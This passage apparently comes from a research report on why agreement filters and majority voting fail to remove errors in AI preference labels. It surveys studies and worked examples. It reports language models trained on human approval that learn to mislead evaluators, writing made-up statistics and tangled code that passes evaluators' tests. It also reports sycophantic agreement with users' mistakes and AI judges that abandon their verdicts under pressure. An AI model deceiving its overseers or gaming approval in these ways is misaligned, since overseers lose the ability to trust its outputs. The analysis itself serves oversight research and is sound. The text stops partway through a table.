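The majority label is wrong when one judge or none is right, which happens on 14.4% of comparisons. An agreement filter that requires unanimity keeps the top and bottom rows, which make up 60.8% of the data. Of the labels it keeps, 8.9% are wrong.

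The filter makes the data cleaner and removes 62% of the errors. But it removes 94% of the errors on ordinary comparisons and only 43% of those on misleading ones, so the share of errors that come from misleading comparisons rises from 62% to 94%. About 77% of the majority labels that the filter discarded were right.

Filtering makes the labels on the misleading comparisons less accurate. The majority was right on 104 of these 1,000 comparisons. The filter keeps 520 of them, and only 8 of those have the right label, so the share of correct labels falls from 10.4% to 1.5%. If the misleading comparisons share a recognizable feature, such as a fluent answer with a hidden mistake, the reward model will be trained on 64 examples that reward the mistake for each one that penalizes it.

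Adding judges lowers the majority's error rate from 14.4% with three judges to 11.8% with five, but the rate then levels off near 10%, which is the share of misleading comparisons. *Jury Theorems* gives the general rule that as a group grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the circumstances its members share point toward the truth, plus half the probability that those circumstances point neither way.

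A developer who applied the reliability formula to these votes would overestimate the judges' accuracy. Any two judges agree on 73.9% of comparisons, which under the formula means that each is right 84.5% of the time. The true figure is 78.5%. The developer would then expect 6.4% of the majority labels and 0.6% of the unanimous ones to be wrong, when the true rates are 14.4% and 8.9%. The developer couldn't detect this error from the votes alone, because three judges who were right 84.5% of the time on every comparison would also agree unanimously on 60.8% of them.

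### Making the comparisons more or less misleading

The result depends mostly on how often judges are right on the misleading comparisons. If each is right with probability $p$, the majority is wrong with one dissenter with probability $3p(1-p)^2$, and wrong with no dissenter with probability $(1-p)^3$. The filter catches only errors with a dissenter, so the share of the majority's errors that it removes is

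$$\frac{3p(1-p)^2}{3p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)^3} = \frac{3p}{1+2p}$$

The next table changes $p$ on the misleading tenth of the data and leaves everything else as it was.

| Chance that a judge is right on the special 10% | Wrong majority labels, whole dataset | Wrong labels after filtering | Errors removed within the 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (same as the rest) | 6.1% | 0.5% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 10.5% | 2.7% | 75% |
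| 0.2 | 14.4% | 8.9% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 15.2% | 12.1% | 25% |
| 0 | 15.5% | 15.7% | 0% |

At 0.5, the comparisons are very hard, but nothing misleads the judges. They guess and often disagree, so the filter removes three quarters of the resulting errors. People who filter ambiguous data usually have this case in mind, and they are right about it. At 0, every judge chooses the misleading answer, so the filter removes none of those errors. The error rate rises slightly because the filter discards only ordinary comparisons, most of which have correct labels.

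Real comparisons don't divide neatly into two kinds, and the 10% and the 0.2 are illustrative. But the formula holds for any group of comparisons on which the judges are equally accurate and err independently. The less accurate the judges are, the smaller the share of the majority's errors that requiring unanimity removes.

### The part of the error that never shows

A developer can't tell from the votes alone which comparisons are misleading. Suppose that in the 1,000 misleading comparisons, the answer most judges chose was actually the better one. The judges would then be right 80% of the time on these comparisons instead of 20%. Every label would stay the same, but the share of unanimous labels that are wrong would fall from 8.9% to 0.6%. Recruiting a hundred more judges of the same sort would not help, because their labels would also look the same in both cases.

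Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, state this limit for supervisors who give numerical judgments. Write the judgment of supervisor $j$ as the truth plus an error, $g_j = f + e_j$. Now shift the truth by any amount $h$ and every error by the opposite amount:

$$(f + h) + (e_j - h) = f + e_j = g_j$$

None of the judgments has changed. Subtracting one supervisor's judgment from another's also cancels the truth, since $g_j - g_k = e_j - e_k$. Disagreement therefore shows how the supervisors' errors differ, but not the part they share.

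Suppose three supervisors rate answer A as better than answer B by 4, 5 and 6 points. If A is really better by 5 points, their errors are −1, 0 and 1. If B is really better by 2 points, their errors are 6, 7 and 8, and all three have chosen the worse answer. The supervisors disagree with each other by the same small amounts in both cases.

Li and Cai call the shift itself elementary, but they add that the missing part can change what a developer should do. In one of their examples, two supervisors give the same judgments in two possible worlds. To get the best student, a developer should give the first supervisor five eighths of the weight in one world and three eighths in the other. Even with unlimited unlabeled data, the developer cannot tell which world is the real one. The shift argument requires neither squared error nor a linear learner, but this example and their other results about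 students assume both. Their experiments also use synthetic data, so the size of the problem in real training is an open question.

An assumption such as Dawid and Skene's can supply some of the missing information, but Li and Cai note that their version of it cannot be verified from unlabeled data. A modest number of trusted labels can provide more. If a developer checked a random 200 of the unanimous comparisons in the worked example, they would find about 18 wrong labels if the special comparisons were misleading, and about one if they were not. The check works only if whoever supplies the trusted labels isn't misled in the same way as the judges.

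### Asking judges to predict the vote

Another response is to ask judges to predict how others will answer, as well as to give their own answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and what share of other people would say yes. Most said yes, presumably because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. "No" was therefore more popular than people had predicted on average, and the method picks this "surprisingly popular" answer.

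Asking how confident people are would not be enough. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two thirds of voters say yes, the yes voters are 67% sure and the no voters are 83% sure. The right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. But voters expect about 81% to say yes to the first question and about 42% to say yes to the second, so "no" is surprisingly popular on the first and "yes" on the second.

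Across 490 questions, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. The capital questions all asked whether a state's most populous city was its capital, which suits the method because many people guess that it is and some know better. The method also helped with pricing art. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of choosing a price above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from a half to about a quarter.

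Prelec and colleagues prove that, with a very large panel of ideal reasoners, the method always finds the answer that the available evidence best supports. These reasoners must know how the votes would split if each answer were true, and differ only in their private evidence. The proof allows for some departures from this ideal, but the dissenters' predictions matter a great deal.

In the flawed-proof example, 80% of overseers chose the flattering answer. Suppose they expect 95% of people to agree with them, while the careful 20% know the flaw is easy to miss and expect 80% to choose the flattering answer. The average prediction for the flattering answer is then 92%, above its actual share of 80%, so the method endorses the accurate answer. But if the careful overseers think the flaw is obvious and expect only 10% to choose the flattering answer, the average prediction falls to 78%, below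 the actual share, and the method endorses the flattering answer.

Li and Cai's argument applies to the predictions too. If the truth were different but everyone gave the same votes and predictions, the method would pick the same answer. Only the assumption about how people reason connects that answer to the truth. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when the evidence is misleading, as it is for the jurors who have seen only the security footage.

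The first attempts with AI judges have been less encouraging. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) tested a version for language models that estimates expected votes from how one model's answer predicts another's, and found it no better than a majority vote. If a developer estimates expected votes from the models' answers alone, the estimates add no information about an error that all the models share.

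Preference datasets also have far smaller panels than the method was designed for. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) had only three AI markers and had to replace the standard calculation with an exploratory variant. With so few judges, many wrong labels are unanimous. The correct answer then gets no votes, so it cannot be more popular than predicted. In the worked example, the method could not correct any of the 542 errors that the agreement filter keeps. At best, it could correct the 900 that drew a dissenting vote, which the filter already removes.

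## What the discarded comparisons contain

In the worked example, the majority label was right on 77% of the comparisons the filter discarded. That figure comes from invented numbers, and the example left out comparisons that are purely a matter of taste. The closest look at real data so far comes from Zhang and colleagues, who read contested comparisons and recorded why the annotators disagreed.

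### Why annotators split

In the unfiltered HelpSteer2 dataset, 24% of comparisons were diverging, meaning that annotators favored different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons. For each one, four annotators picked the better answer or called a tie, and marked whether the better answer was significantly or only slightly better. By the same definition, 39% of these comparisons were diverging.

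From 100 random diverging comparisons in each dataset, they drew up a list of ten causes.

| Cause of the split | Example of a prompt | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Is gold or silver better for a gift necklace? | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in writing | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
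| Technical level | Explain Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | How to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | A garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | A question with a prejudiced premise | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | Find a generator of a group of integers | 14% | 24% |

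Each column adds up to about 160% because one comparison can have several causes. A comparison in which the longer answer also contains a false claim counts in two rows, and the table can't show which difference influenced the annotators. The samples were also small. When three of the researchers assigned causes to 50 more comparisons from each dataset, their agreement on the full set of causes was only moderate, at 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

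Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' individual preferences, not their errors, since factors such as length, technical level or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of them. If that is right, an agreement filter mostly discards comparisons on which nobody was clearly wrong.

The last row of the table counts comparisons in which a flaw in an answer helped cause the split, whether or not an annotator made a mistake. In the example, one answer proposes the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and doesn't find generators. An annotator who overlooked this made a mistake. But two annotators can notice the same flaw and disagree about how much it matters, and then perhaps neither is mistaken. Annotators' mistakes can turn up in other rows too. The garbled sum reads "Three x 9 minus s3v3n", and one answer says that nobody can evaluate it. An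 annotator who preferred that answer may not have seen that the sum means 27 − 7.

The error row makes up between 5% and 6% of all comparisons in both datasets (14% of 39% in one and 24% of 24% in the other). The study did not check whether the labels were correct when annotators agreed, so it has no matching figure for those comparisons. Flawed answers that fooled every annotator could be rarer or more common than those that split them.

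### Ratings with no preference behind them

Calling a split a matter of taste assumes that each annotator has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often have none. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered almost at random when asked the same political question months apart. People with no opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

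Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, an AI training dataset in which people score a model's replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which the same person had scored identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes. In one, an annotator rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. The 44 cases were selected for inconsistency, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are in the dataset as a whole.

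Dropping the ratings of "Hello" does no harm. A constructed preference is more useful, because someone who would choose answer A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A. Annotators may also understand the criterion differently, which repeated questions don't detect. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can answer consistently and still disagree with the other.

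Ghafouri and colleagues then tested what happens when a developer removes inconsistent annotators. They used *PluriHarms* (2026), which has 150 prompts, chosen to include many borderline cases, and 100 people's ratings of how harmful each one is. For each annotator and each theme, such as privacy, they computed

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many ratings drawn at random from the same annotator}}$$

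A value near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. On a scale of 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half.

To imitate the small panels that developers use, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the counts in their appendix imply 11%. Compared with using everyone, 17 of 150 verdicts flip when only the consistent half votes, and 11 flip when only the inconsistent half does. The 18.6% figure probably adds the two counts, which total 28, or 18.7% of prompts.

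Even at 11%, the removal raises the average rating. If inconsistent annotators were merely noisy, their ratings would scatter around the same average as everyone else's, and dropping them would make the verdicts steadier without shifting them. A model trained on the filtered ratings would presumably treat more requests as harmful, so the developer would have made it stricter while intending only to clean the data. There is no answer key to show which half of the annotators was right.

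The measure may also penalize careful judgment. An annotator who rates mild privacy prompts 10 and serious ones 90 has a high variance within the theme, even if they would repeat every rating exactly, while one who rates every privacy prompt 80 looks consistent. Since *PluriHarms* includes prompts from harmless to severe by design, the filter may remove some of the annotators who best distinguish between them.

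### Annotators who defend a choice they never made

Developers could ask annotators to confirm their labels, but an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that the confirmation would mean little. Fifty crowd workers each judged 20 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset. After four of these, they saw the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and had to justify their choice. The workers pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%. One worker had chosen a reply that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other reply, which says that Lucifer is a planet, the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

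This doesn't mean that 91% of preferences are arbitrary. In 69 of the 200 cases, the written reason still fitted the answer the worker had originally chosen, so the worker remembered something of it but didn't object. The page also hid the alternative, whereas annotation sites often keep both answers on the screen. Still, the result is a good reason not to tell annotators what they chose before asking them to check their choice. The reviewers in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study, described in the first section, judged their old labels with no names attached, which made it harder to defend a label just because it was theirs.

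Even before any swap, the workers in Wu's experiment agreed with the dataset's recorded labels only 56% of the time. Some of the mismatch comes from disagreement between people, but part of it may come from individuals judging inconsistently, and an agreement filter can't separate the two.

### Drop the close calls, or label them better

Wu also tested whether wrong labels do more harm on some comparisons than on others. Wu trained two small reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's dataset after reversing the labels on either the 30% with the highest margins or the 30% with the lowest. The margin is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one.

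Reversing the lowest-margin labels did far more damage. The smaller model disagreed on 40% of test comparisons with a model trained on the original labels, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the highest-margin labels. Reversing a random 30% of the labels produced 20% disagreement, and reversing a random half, which leaves nothing to learn, produced 44%. The larger model showed the same pattern.

This is hard to reconcile with other results on the same dataset. In the ten-model experiment, GPT-4 agreed with only 54% of the labels near a gap of zero, which is close to chance, so reversing those labels should change little. If the lowest margins were instead the most negative ones, the reversed labels would largely be ones that the scoring model rejected, and reversing such labels has helped elsewhere. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of labels in this dataset that a reward model rejected, and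 the trained assistant's score rose from 51.0 to 55.7.

The training formula doesn't explain Wu's result either. At a score gap of $g$ in favor of the chosen answer, a label pushes the gap up with strength $\sigma(-g)$. The reversed label pushes it down with strength $\sigma(g)$. Reversal therefore changes the push by

$$\sigma(-g) + \sigma(g) = 1$$

whether the comparison is a close call or a clear one. Wu does not say which model's scores ranked the comparisons, or whether the ranking ignored the sign of the margin. Without those details, the experiment is weak evidence about any particular filter.

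If the finding holds, developers could respond in opposite ways. They could drop close comparisons, because overseers err most often on them and those errors do the most harm, or they could label them better. The experiment supports better labeling, because reversing a set of labels can only do this much harm if the model learned something from the original labels. A developer who drops the comparisons also loses what the model would have learned from them.

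Liu and colleagues took the second approach in the first stage of Skywork's process. They ran their current reward model on comparisons that people had verified, and used each one to fetch similar comparisons from the unverified pool for relabeling. If the model got the verified label wrong, they fetched eight. If it got the label right, they fetched $8(1-p)$, rounded up, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that label. They fetched four comparisons when the probability was 0.55 and one when it was 0.95. A margin filter would have removed comparisons like the one at 0.55 and kept those like the one at 0.95.

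### What happens when someone looks again

Relabeling helps only if a more careful judge would reach a better-supported verdict. To test this directly, researchers could have experts judge the comparisons that an agreement filter discards, with research tools and without seeing the votes, and count how often the majority was wrong. No published study seems to have done exactly this, but several have done something similar.

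When the right label depends on a fact, reviewing a disagreement usually resolves it. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), which is not about preferences, two experts labeled examples separately, then discussed their disagreements and resolved nearly all of them. Of the labels they changed, 69% were changed to record a contradiction that one expert had missed. An agreement filter would have discarded those examples, although one of the two experts had labeled them correctly.

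Other cases remain unresolved even after human review. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a human review of 183 test items on which an AI judge had disputed the official label. The review ended without a clear verdict on 36 of them, about a fifth, because both answers were acceptable, neither was, or nobody could tell.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) checked votes from a public website where users compare two anonymous models. Graduate students acting as experts judged 160 randomly chosen comparisons again, looking up the facts and taking three to five minutes on each. They agreed with the users on 73% to 83% of comparisons, and with each other on 79% in one set and 90% in the other. Chiang and colleagues put the gap between experts and users at 5 to 10 points and attribute most of it to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Almost all of the gap came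 from one set, in which GPT-4-Turbo faced a much weaker model. In the other set, one of the experts agreed with the users more often than with the other expert. Because the comparisons were chosen at random, these figures understate the share of contested votes that need correcting if mistakes cluster where people disagree. At four minutes each, an expert would need about 67 hours to check 1,000 contested comparisons.

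An AI model can check labels faster. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, measured how a model's confidence in each label in Anthropic's dataset changed when the model was first shown a similar labeled comparison. They flagged the 8,500 most extreme cases and asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge each one alongside the similar comparison that contradicted it most. Gemini judged the flagged label to be at fault in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for randomly chosen labels. It therefore faulted flagged labels about twice as often as random ones, but did not fault about two thirds of them.

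Song and colleagues then compared deletion with repair. Deleting nearly everything flagged removed 8,344 comparisons, including 4,969 that Gemini had cleared. Repair reversed 2,890 labels and deleted 974 comparisons in which both answers were faulty. A model trained on the repaired data agreed with the recorded preference in 68.96% of held-out comparisons, compared with 68.79% after deletion and 68.45% with no cleaning. Each version had only one training run, so the difference between repair and deletion is too small to mean much.

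The verdicts also depend on the judge. The team had Gemini look for errors in the held-out data, then had models from Meta and Anthropic judge the same cases. All three models gave the same verdict in only 48% of cases. Gemini marked 191 labels as wrong, and the other two models both rejected only 38 of those.

In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts labeled each comparison. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. On 9.2% of these, about 265, the crowd workers and the experts chose opposite winners. A developer who had hired only the crowd workers would have seen two matching labels on each and kept them all. With all four annotators, the labels split two to two, and an agreement filter would discard these comparisons.

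The experts' choices are not necessarily correct. Across the whole dataset, the two experts on a comparison disagreed with each other half the time, and some of the 265 reversals are probably matters of taste. But where the experts did notice something that both crowd workers had missed, AI judges would be a poor way to recover it. All three that Jha tested agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

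## Mistakes that overseers share and filters keep

In Jha's data, both crowd workers agreed on some choices that were open to doubt, and only the experts' labels revealed this. Studies with an answer key can count how often people or AI judges approve a wrong answer. Few of them report how often several judges made the same mistake on the same item, although that determines whether an agreement filter would have caught the mistake.

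### People who preferred a persuasive falsehood

Language models often tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether human judges reward it. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and had a language model write one paragraph correcting each mistake and one defending it. To make the defense persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowd workers, told not to look anything up, then chose between the two paragraphs.

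The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. A reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2, trained partly on human choices, scored the defense of the error higher than the correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the alternative was a bare denial such as "I don't think that's right", it scored the defense higher 95% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues looked at both individual and majority votes, but they don't report how often all five workers chose the falsehood, so we can't tell how many of these errors an agreement filter would have kept. They list collecting more votes as one possible remedy, which would help where only a minority of people were fooled. They also concede that a few of the "misconceptions" may be true, in which case some of the apparent errors were correct choices.

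The same researchers looked for this bias in ordinary preference data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 of Anthropic's comparisons using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to predict the human choice from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

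A bias of 6 percentage points mostly changes the outcome of close comparisons, which a margin filter drops, but the bias can still survive the filter. Suppose each of 1,000 comparisons pairs a flattering answer with a frank one. The frank answer's true advantage, in reward-model points, is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Overseers add 0.24 points to the flattering answer, enough to raise an even chance of winning to 56% under the Bradley-Terry formula, and pick the answer with the higher total. The filter drops every comparison whose totals differ by less than 1.39 points.

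| | Flattering answer wins | Frank answer wins | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers without the bias | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Overseers with the bias | 595 | 405 | 95 |
| The biased labels after filtering | 125 | 52 | 0 |

The filter removes all 95 errors, because none of them has a gap above 0.24. But overseers prefer the flattering answer in 71% of the remaining comparisons, up from 60% before filtering. A preferred flattering answer passes the filter only if it is better by at least 1.15 points, while a preferred frank answer has to be better by at least 1.63. A reward model trained on the remaining data has to set its boundary between those two groups, and the midpoint favors flattery by 0.24 points, the same as the overseers' original bias. So a developer could remove every wrong label that a bias produced and still train the model to have that bias.

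The bias is stronger in some datasets than in others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to measure how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset labeled by people in five countries. Much of the bias was a preference for agreeing with users who were right. On valid factual claims, the gap was over 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena.

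The datasets differed when users were wrong. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer was favored by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but disfavored by 2.3 in Community Alignment. These results are good evidence against a general preference for flattery, though there could still be a strong one on particular topics and platforms.

An agreement filter can't be applied to Chatbot Arena's votes as they stand, because each comes from a single user, who also wrote the prompt. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that having users judge replies to their own prompts makes the bias worse, since people who hold a misconception tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. If they are right, a second judge who doesn't share the misconception would often expose the error. But Anthropic's workers also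 judged replies to their own messages, and their preference for undeserved agreement on moral questions was small, so the conjecture needs a direct test.

### Evaluators who made more mistakes after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model to win approval affects human judgment of its output. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own tests.

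The researchers trained one reading model with a reward model built from human ratings of similar arguments, and another with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how evaluators checked programs in a pilot study. Human approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points for the three models respectively, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

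| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors judging the model after its training than before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem came from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning itself.

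The trained reading models made up convincing statistics and kept their arguments consistent, whereas the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators could hardly follow, so they relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them, and the evaluator could easily see its errors.

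Evaluators in this study judged single answers, not pairs, and the study doesn't report how often several of them made the same mistake on the same answer. A rough calculation from the averages for the first reading model assumes that three evaluators judge each wrong answer independently. Before training, all three would approve 7% of the wrong answers and all three would reject 21%. After training, all three would approve 28% and all three would reject 4%. If a developer kept only unanimous verdicts on these answers, the share of mistaken verdicts would rise from 25% to 87%. A majority vote would do little better, approving 37% of the wrong answers before training and 72% after, because each evaluator would now approve more than half of them. If evaluators tend to fall for the same arguments, they would unanimously approve even more wrong answers.

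Filtering by stated confidence would remove some mistaken approvals and keep others. On the reading task, evaluators more often approved wrong answers with 100% confidence after training, and the filter would keep those verdicts. On the programming task, the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, so a strict filter would remove many of the new errors.

These models were small, the time limits were tight, and only ten students judged the programs. Evaluators on the reading task chose between two answers and were wrong more than 40% of the time from the start. Better-equipped judges might have done better. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar weakness without such a training step. Over three rounds of rating AI answers, its evaluators relied increasingly on surface cues and accepted wrong but well-formed answers. The tasks and rating forms changed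 between rounds, so it is hard to tell why the evaluators' judgments shifted.

### How training on approval changes the errors that remain

Developers often collect new comparisons using answers from the model they have just trained. That model was trained to give the kinds of answers earlier overseers approved of, so the new comparisons contain a different mix of errors from the old ones.

Shapira and colleagues work out the change for an idealized version of RLHF. The trained model's probability of giving answer $y$ is its original probability, reweighted by the answer's score:

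$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes toward high scores. If two kinds of answer differ in score by $g$, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring kind over the other by $e^{\beta g}$. In the flawed-proof example, the flattering answer scored 1.39 points higher. If the original model praises the flawed proof 20% of the time, the trained model will praise it 50% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 80% at $\beta = 2$.

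Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, 30% are obviously wrong and 10% are convincingly wrong. Overseers can't tell the convincing errors from correct answers, so by the same formula, the reward model scores both 1.39 points above the obvious errors.

| | Correct | Obviously wrong | Convincingly wrong | Convincing share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
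| Trained, $\beta = 1$ | 77% | 10% | 13% | 57% |
| Trained, $\beta = 2$ | 83% | 3% | 14% | 84% |

The model has improved, but a filter that worked well on the first batch of comparisons will catch a smaller share of the errors in the next, as with the misleading comparisons in the three-judge example. More training of the same kind won't remove the convincing errors. As $\beta$ grows, their share of the answers approaches one in seven, because the reward model scores them as highly as correct answers.

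In practice, answers of the same kind get different scores, and Shapira and colleagues show that this variation affects whether training increases flattery. Under weak training, flattery increases if flattering answers score higher on average. Under strong training, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can increase it even if corrections score higher on average. The effect also depends on how much the original model's answers vary, because a model that almost always corrects the user produces few flattering answers for training to promote.

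One experiment tested how often real reward models favor the wrong response, using factual questions in which a simulated user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. Each prompt had 64 generated responses that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement with the user's mistake more common, and the effect grew with the number of responses. On the other prompts, it made such agreement rarer. Training on approval therefore corrects some mistakes while making others more frequent. A margin filter that used these reward models would keep the wrong preference wherever the score gap was large.

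Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic also found mixed results. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while others decreased when they used its reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. In a harsher test, they instructed a model to defend the hardest misconceptions and used the reward model to choose among 4,096 attempts. About 75% of the chosen answers still supported the falsehood. Choosing a truthful answer whenever there was one would have reduced this to about 25%.

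A developer who watches only the reward score may not notice labeling errors. Wu trained reward models on data with up to half of the labels reversed at random, then used them to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels reversed, a model trained on the original labels scored the picks no higher than random choices. The corrupted model's own scores still kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

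### AI judges with the same blind spots

Replacing people with several AI judges helps if the judges make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this by comparing how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent. For judges that choose between two answers, the calculation, leaving aside their confidence, is

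$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

If two judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 82% of comparisons, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they instead agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and they are both wrong on 5.5%. After an agreement filter, 6% of the remaining labels would be wrong, compared with 1.2% for independent judges. The developer would see only that agreement was higher and fewer comparisons were discarded.

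Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84 across judges. This is partly because better models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

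They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A second judge's agreement is therefore weaker evidence that a label is correct than the judge's accuracy suggests, although better judges still make fewer mistakes in total. The study didn't test agreement filters on preference data, and its judges are now old, so the size of the effect for current models is uncertain.

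Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies that found AI judges are biased toward their own output. If each judge favored only its own answers, a panel of different models would often split, and an agreement filter would drop the comparison. But if judges also favor answers from similar models, as the newer results suggest, they could unanimously prefer an AI's answer to a better one by a person.

AI judges can also agree because one has seen another's verdict. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between answers and then pressed them to change their choices. Among the thirteen models with clean results, the median model changed its choice in 91.4% of trials. A developer who shows a judge the existing label before asking for a second opinion should therefore expect agreement whether or not the label is right.

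### Errors in the labeling procedure

Some wrong labels come from how a dataset was built, and even perfect judges wouldn't prevent them. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which an AI model rated the answers. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by reading examples, months after the release.

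Wu doesn't report the size of the mistaken rating gaps, which determines whether a margin filter would keep them. If a bug records a rating of 1 as 10, it makes one of the worst answers a clear winner, and the filter will keep that comparison before almost any other. If the bug only reorders answers with similar ratings, the filter will drop most of the wrong comparisons. A second rating would expose either kind of error, provided it didn't pass through the same faulty code.

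Safety datasets have a different problem. The "chosen" answer may be only the less harmful of two. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had GPT-4o-mini classify every answer in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, and in part of Anthropic's dataset. It classified 82.2% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe. Kumar and colleagues call these labels "effectively inverted", but their published percentages imply otherwise.

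| Verdict on the two answers | PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic's data |
|---|---|---|
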